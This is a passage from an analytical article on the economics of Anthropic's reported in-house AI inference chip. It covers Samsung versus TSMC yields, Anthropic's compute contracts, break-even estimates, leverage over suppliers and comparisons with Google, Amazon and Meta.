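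Dies from Samsung would also add to Anthropic's total supply without displacing the processors it uses now. TSMC makes most of those processors, whether Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon sells them, so another chip from TSMC might partly displace them by taking up capacity in its factories and packaging lines.

Price is a weaker argument. TSMC's 2 nm wafers cost about 50% more than its 3 nm wafers, and it reportedly gives no discounts even to its biggest customers. But what matters is the cost of each working die:

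cost per working die = price per wafer ÷ (dies per wafer × yield)

If TSMC's yield on an 8 cm² die were 70% and Samsung's were 50%, Samsung would have to charge about $21,400 per wafer to match TSMC's price per working die at $30,000 per wafer. If Samsung's yield were 17%, it would have to charge about $7,300. Samsung may be unwilling to offer discounts that large, since a headline from late August implies that it raised its prices before TSMC did.

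Samsung could instead charge only for dies that work, which would shift the risk of a poor yield from Anthropic to Samsung. It can afford to do this for a first run of 12,500 wafers, and it badly needs customers to close the gap with TSMC. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC had 72.5% of the foundry market and Samsung had 5.9%. On those terms, Samsung would be a sensible choice even at a yield of 30%, provided the working chips met their power target. If Anthropic had to pay for every wafer, it would be better off waiting for results from a large die, such as Tesla's, before committing.

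## Why would Anthropic want its own chip, and could it pay?

Anthropic could recover the cost of its own chip, but the reported first run would probably leave little margin. If development cost $500 million, each of 200,000 chips would have to save $2,500 compared with buying the same computing power elsewhere. Software, racks and a corrected version of the chip could raise that to about $7,000. Spread over two million chips, the same costs would come to $700 each. The best-documented motive is the shortage of processors, which led Anthropic to spend $5 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026.

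### Who supplies Anthropic now

In November 2026, Anthropic put its purchase and lease obligations, most of which are for computing, at $900.9 billion in an amended prospectus for its planned stock market listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and about half of the total is due before the end of 2030.

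| Supplier | Chips | Power | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | TPUs | 1 GW during 2026 | at least $121.3 billion |
| Broadcom | Google-designed TPUs | about 3.5 GW from 2027 | up to $42 billion of rent on credit |
| Amazon | Trainium | up to 5 GW | at least $110.0 billion |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | up to 1 GW | at least $44.9 billion |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | not reported | up to $120.5 billion through 2029 |
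| AMD | MI450 GPUs | 2 GW | not reported |

The minimums for the three cloud companies, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity, come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) took the SpaceX figure from the October version of the prospectus. Amazon's capacity comes from Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Forkast reports that AMD may invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic alongside its deal. Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced the capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, in November 2025.

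The 3.5 GW figure comes from a Broadcom filing. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic can use that capacity only if it continues to do well commercially. Anthropic (2026) was vaguer in its April announcement, promising "multiple gigawatts" of TPUs from 2027.

The table omits smaller deals. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) lists a reported $6.8 billion contract with the cloud company CoreWeave and a lease of about 401 MW from the data centre operator TeraWulf. Outsiders can't easily check the full list. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, but only four were named in both the prospectus and the partner's filings.

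Anthropic also plans to run more of its own infrastructure through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners will find the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the computing equipment. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. These sites would suit a custom chip, which Anthropic might struggle to place in a competitor's cloud.

Anthropic does not appear to want to replace its suppliers. In July it said that chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia would remain central to its strategy. After confirming the chip plan in August, it gave a similar assurance that also covered AMD, according to Channel Insider's *Why Anthropic’s Chips Matter for the Channel*.

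### Cheaper tokens

Computing is Anthropic's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue was $11.6 billion. Part of that spending is profit for suppliers, and a company with its own chip can avoid paying some of that profit. The American Bazaar gives this as the reason Amazon's Trainium provides more computing per dollar.

Liu, an outside analyst, interprets the project as a way to cut inference costs, but Anthropic has not published a cost target.

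An inference chip could reduce only part of Anthropic's computing bill. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. At that rate, serving customers costs less than $6 billion a year. If the chip did a quarter of that work 30% more cheaply, it would save less than $450 million a year.

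The bill should be much larger by the time the chip arrives. Obligations due before the end of 2030 average about $106 billion a year. If a third of that went on serving customers, Anthropic would save about $2.7 billion a year under the same assumptions, although doing that much work would take far more than 200,000 chips. An inference chip would also suit some research, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge numbers of trial answers.

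### More chips in a shortage

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The company attributed the loss mainly to a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations and $5 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If the short-term computing cost 50% more, Anthropic paid a premium of about $1.7 billion in three months, more than three times the $500 million that a chip might cost to develop.

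The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes Anthropic's scramble for computing capacity after unexpected demand for its products Claude Code and Cowork. Wang (2026), in *Anthropic builds in-house chip design team*, and The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Confirms It Is Building An In-House Chip Team For Claude* (2026) both present the chip team as a response to the shortage.

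The chip is unlikely to be used before 2028, which is too late to help with the current shortage. It would help with a later one only if processors were still the scarce part. Having Samsung make the dies would avoid TSMC's crowded factories, but the chips would still need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the same three companies that supply everyone else. They would also need electricity, and if power were short, an inefficient chip would make poor use of it.

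By 2029 Anthropic could have too much capacity. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, estimated from Anthropic's contracts that its capacity would grow from 2 GW at the start of 2026 to more than 30 GW by the end of the decade. The capacity shortage explains why Anthropic started the project, but it is a weaker reason to expect the chip to pay for itself.

### A chip that fits Claude

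The only motive Anthropic has stated publicly is that designing chips and models together would make Claude faster and more efficient. Nobody has published an estimate of the gain.

The reported specification closely resembles that of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and shows little sign of such tailoring. Anthropic could still have tailored parts that no report describes, such as the memory inside the processor or the links between chips.

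Anthropic already gets some of this benefit. According to Forlini, it spent years building software that assigns each workload to a suitable chip across its cloud providers. A custom chip would therefore help most with work that runs badly on every existing accelerator. Anthropic has the measurements to identify that work but has not said publicly whether there is enough of it to justify a chip.

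### Leverage over suppliers

Google, Amazon and Microsoft supply Anthropic, compete with it, own shares in it and buy its models. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that these companies could put their own computing needs first, and could learn about its business from what it orders. Anthropic Direct is partly a way to reduce Anthropic's dependence on them, and a custom chip could be another.

Depending on a supplier can be expensive. Either side can end the SpaceX arrangement on 90 days' notice, and PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's capacity would cost $3–5 billion in duplicate capacity, software changes and slower service. A custom chip could not replace the lost capacity in 90 days, but an established second source would make a supplier's threat to leave less serious.

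A 1 percent price cut on the $276.2 billion that Anthropic owes the three cloud companies would save it $2.8 billion, more than five times the $500 million development cost. But Anthropic has already signed those contracts, so a chip would help only when it negotiates new ones. Liu expected the project to affect how Anthropic divides its orders among custom-chip suppliers, which would matter more in a contest between Broadcom and its rivals than in talks with Amazon.

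The chip would give Anthropic little leverage over Broadcom if Broadcom designed it. Broadcom already leases TPUs to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent as notes, a form of debt. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued during a breach of the agreement (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Analysts at the bank Mizuho estimate that Broadcom would earn $42 billion in AI revenue from Anthropic in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. At an assumed $15,000 each, 200,000 custom chips would bring in $3 billion, so Broadcom would have little reason to make them cheap enough to displace the TPUs.

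No public document shows that bargaining is one of Anthropic's aims. But a company that wanted leverage probably wouldn't announce it, so the lack of such a document is only weak evidence either way.

### How large is a run of 200,000 chips?

The chips alone would draw 260 MW, but contracts quoted in gigawatts usually refer to the capacity of whole racks or sites. The earlier estimate of 425–500 MW for a complete site is therefore a fairer comparison. The table shows both figures.

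| Compared with | Total | Chips only | Complete site |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPUs through Broadcom from 2027 | 3.5 GW | 7% | 12–14% |
| Anthropic's demand on Broadcom in 2028 | 10 GW | 3% | 4–5% |
| All of Anthropic's capacity by about 2030 | 30 GW | 0.9% | 1.4–1.7% |

22V Research based its 10 GW figure on Broadcom's September earnings call and its 30 GW figure on many separate announcements. Neither figure has a clear definition of capacity, so even the last column is approximate.

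The run looks larger when measured by number of chips. Under a 2025 agreement with Google, Anthropic can use up to one million TPUs. Nenni repeats this figure in *Google’s 400,000-Chip Monster Tensor Processing Unit Just Destroyed NVIDIA's Future!* on the chip industry forum SemiWiki. A run of 200,000 chips would be a fifth of that maximum. If all one million TPUs were Ironwoods, the reported chips would have about 17% of their combined 8-bit compute.

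Tom's Hardware links the Google agreement to the 1 GW of capacity arriving in 2026, which also allows a rough comparison of efficiency. If that gigawatt powers all one million TPUs, each needs about 1,000 W including its share of the server, compared with about 2,000 W for the reported chip. Google may deliver fewer than a million, which would make the TPUs look less efficient.

### Is the first run a trial?

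The run is small compared with Anthropic's other capacity, which fits TechPowerUp's suggestion, reprinted on Design & Reuse, that it is a trial. But if each chip and its share of the rack cost $20,000, the hardware would cost $4 billion, excluding buildings.

A commercial trial would need more chips than a purely technical one, because Anthropic would want to know how often the chips fail, how much work the software takes and what each answer costs over months of real traffic. Even so, it would probably need tens of thousands, not 200,000.

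An earlier reported order to Samsung was almost the same size. In 2024, TechPowerUp covered a claim that Naver, a South Korean internet company, would buy 150,000 to 200,000 of Samsung's Mach-1 AI chips at $3,756 each, or up to $750 million in total. TechPowerUp thought the order was a stopgap while the two companies designed a better chip together. Naver is not known to have received anywhere near that many chips, so a reported volume may not match what is delivered.

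The 200,000 chips are more likely to be a first instalment than a trial. Anthropic could test the earliest chips while Samsung made the rest, then decide whether to order more. How much it could save by stopping early would depend on its contract. The $4 billion would be about 6% of the obligations due in the year after September 2026, so Anthropic could afford the loss if ordering the chips proved a mistake.

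### How many chips would cover the development cost?

The break-even calculation is short:

chips needed = development cost ÷ saving per chip

The first reports of Anthropic's interest in making its own chip, in April 2026, put the cost of developing an advanced AI chip at about $500 million. *Anthropic Eyes Custom Chips Amid $30B Claude Surge*, a web summary of that news, says this covers engineers and validating the manufacturing process. The figure is a general one, not a budget for Anthropic's design. Spread over 200,000 chips, it would be $2,500 per chip, or $250 over two million.

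| Saving per chip | Chips needed at $500 million | Chips needed at $1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 500,000 | 1,400,000 |
| $2,500 | 200,000 | 560,000 |
| $7,000 | 71,000 | 200,000 |
| $10,000 | 50,000 | 140,000 |

The saving per chip is harder to estimate because it depends on the price of the computing power the chip replaces. A useful yardstick from Campbell and Pau is the $35 billion order that Broadcom is backing for one gigawatt of capacity, which works out at $35 per watt. If the reported chip did half as much work per watt as the TPUs it replaced, 2,000 W of its capacity would do the work of 1,000 W of TPUs, worth $35,000.

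The chip would need another 1,000 W to do that work. Over five years at 8 cents per kWh, the electricity would cost about $3,500, or about $4,000 including losses between the grid and the racks. Building the extra data center capacity would cost $10,000–12,000 at $10–12 million per megawatt, but the building can outlast several generations of chips, so perhaps a third of that cost should count toward this chip. The extra electricity and construction would together cost about $8,000.

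The chip and its share of the rack would therefore have to cost less than $27,000 to save anything. If they cost $20,000, each chip would save $7,000. Anthropic would recover $500 million after about 71,000 chips, and the first run would be clearly profitable. The $8,000 penalty is more than three times the development cost per chip in this example, so efficiency would matter more than keeping development costs low.

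### What the simple sum leaves out

A working chip needs much more than a finished design. In the next table, only the $500 million comes from published coverage, and the other amounts are assumptions.

| One-time cost | Amount | Per chip, 200,000 made | Per chip, 2 million made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip development | $500 million | $2,500 | $250 |
| Software: 200 engineers for three years at $1 million a year each | $600 million | $3,000 | $300 |
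| Design of boards, racks and cooling | $150 million | $750 | $75 |
| A failed first version | $150 million | $750 | $75 |
| Total | $1.4 billion | $7,000 | $700 |

With these additions, the first run would only just break even at a saving of $7,000 per chip. At the same saving, two million chips would leave a profit of $12.6 billion, but they would need 4–5 GW of site capacity, about as much as Anthropic expects from its TPU deals for 2026 and 2027. One design would probably not stay competitive long enough to reach two million chips. If it took three generations, each with a one-time cost of $1.4 billion, that cost would average $2,100 per chip.

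Anthropic would pay Broadcom a profit on every chip, so making more chips would not lower that profit per chip. Suppose the silicon, memory and packaging cost $7,500 per chip and Broadcom kept half of the selling price. Anthropic would then pay $15,000 for the chip, leaving a tight $5,000 of the $20,000 for the chip's share of the server, rack and network. If Anthropic did more of the work itself, Broadcom's margin would fall but Anthropic's development cost would rise.

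A delay could erase the chip's savings, because suppliers' prices are likely to fall while Anthropic waits. If the cost of equivalent TPU capacity dropped by 20% in a year, from $35,000 to $28,000, a chip that arrived a year late would lose its entire $7,000 saving. Delay could therefore do more damage than a failed first version, which might do harm mainly by adding months to the schedule.

Claude could make development cheaper. The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude's Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors* reports that Anthropic is seeing how much its models can help it design its own chips. Anthropic has an interest in telling investors this, but OpenAI's experience with Jalapeño makes some benefit likely. Claude cannot lower the price of masks, wafers or memory, though it might prevent a costly mistake.

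### The case against

Anthropic's existing contracts are a serious obstacle. If Anthropic has to pay Google or Amazon whether or not it uses their capacity, moving work to its own chip saves nothing. The chip can save money only by replacing capacity that Anthropic has not yet ordered.

That works if demand keeps growing. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that computing costs fell from about twice Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of revenue a year later, because revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity it had already committed to. That share can also rise again. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its bills stay fixed. In a slowdown, Anthropic would have idle TPUs and no work for its new chip.

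Software is a second cost, and it is easy to underestimate. Anthropic already has to adapt every new model to Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs. The 200 engineers in the example above would cost $200 million a year. If they instead made Anthropic's existing chips 1% more efficient, they would save about $1 billion a year at the average spending expected through 2030. Anthropic could hire people for both jobs, but few engineers can write fast programs for accelerators, and every large AI company wants to hire them.

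The chip could also be out of date when it arrives in 2028 or later. A company that rents chips can switch to better ones when its contract allows, but Anthropic would have to keep using its own until they wore out or were no longer worth the electricity to run. This is an objection to the reported specification more than to a custom chip in general, because Anthropic could still choose newer memory or wait for a better design.

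Financing for AI was also tightening in late 2026. Development money earns nothing until the chips are in use. At the 9% that Anthropic pays on Broadcom's notes, $1.4 billion spent two years before the first chip arrives grows to about $1.66 billion, and that interest adds roughly $1,300 per chip in a run of 200,000. Buildings and wafers would require much more money, but renting or buying other chips takes money too.

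Anthropic can afford the $1.4 billion development cost, which is about 1% of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says it has on hand. If success meant two million chips that each saved $7,000, Anthropic would save $14 billion, so a 10% chance of success would justify spending $1.4 billion. This assumes that Anthropic would learn of a failure before it ordered large numbers of chips. If it found out only after paying for the first run, it could lose several billion dollars more.

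### What happened at Google, Amazon and Meta

Google's experience is the best evidence that a custom chip can pay. Google is on its eighth generation of TPUs. Ma and Liu note in *How Google’s AI Chips Stack Up to Nvidia’s* that two of the world's best AI models, from Google and Anthropic, were developed entirely or partly on Google's chips. Amazon's Trainium has also become competitive on cost after a decade of work by the company's chip designers.

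Google and Amazon can spread their chip development costs more widely than Anthropic could, because they use their chips themselves and also rent them to others. As one of their largest customers, Anthropic already helps pay for the next TPU and the next Trainium. But Anthropic is one of the few AI companies that could use hundreds of thousands of chips of one type without renting any out. It also has experience adding new hardware, because it already runs Claude on several kinds of chip.

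Meta is a less encouraging example. It dropped its first in-house inference chip in 2022 after a disappointing small deployment, then hurriedly ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs. The small deployment limited its losses on the chip itself. Meta later used its own chips to rank posts and advertisements, a narrower and more predictable task than running a large language model. If its own chip failed, Anthropic would be better protected against a rushed purchase because it already has TPUs, Trainium chips and GPUs under contract.
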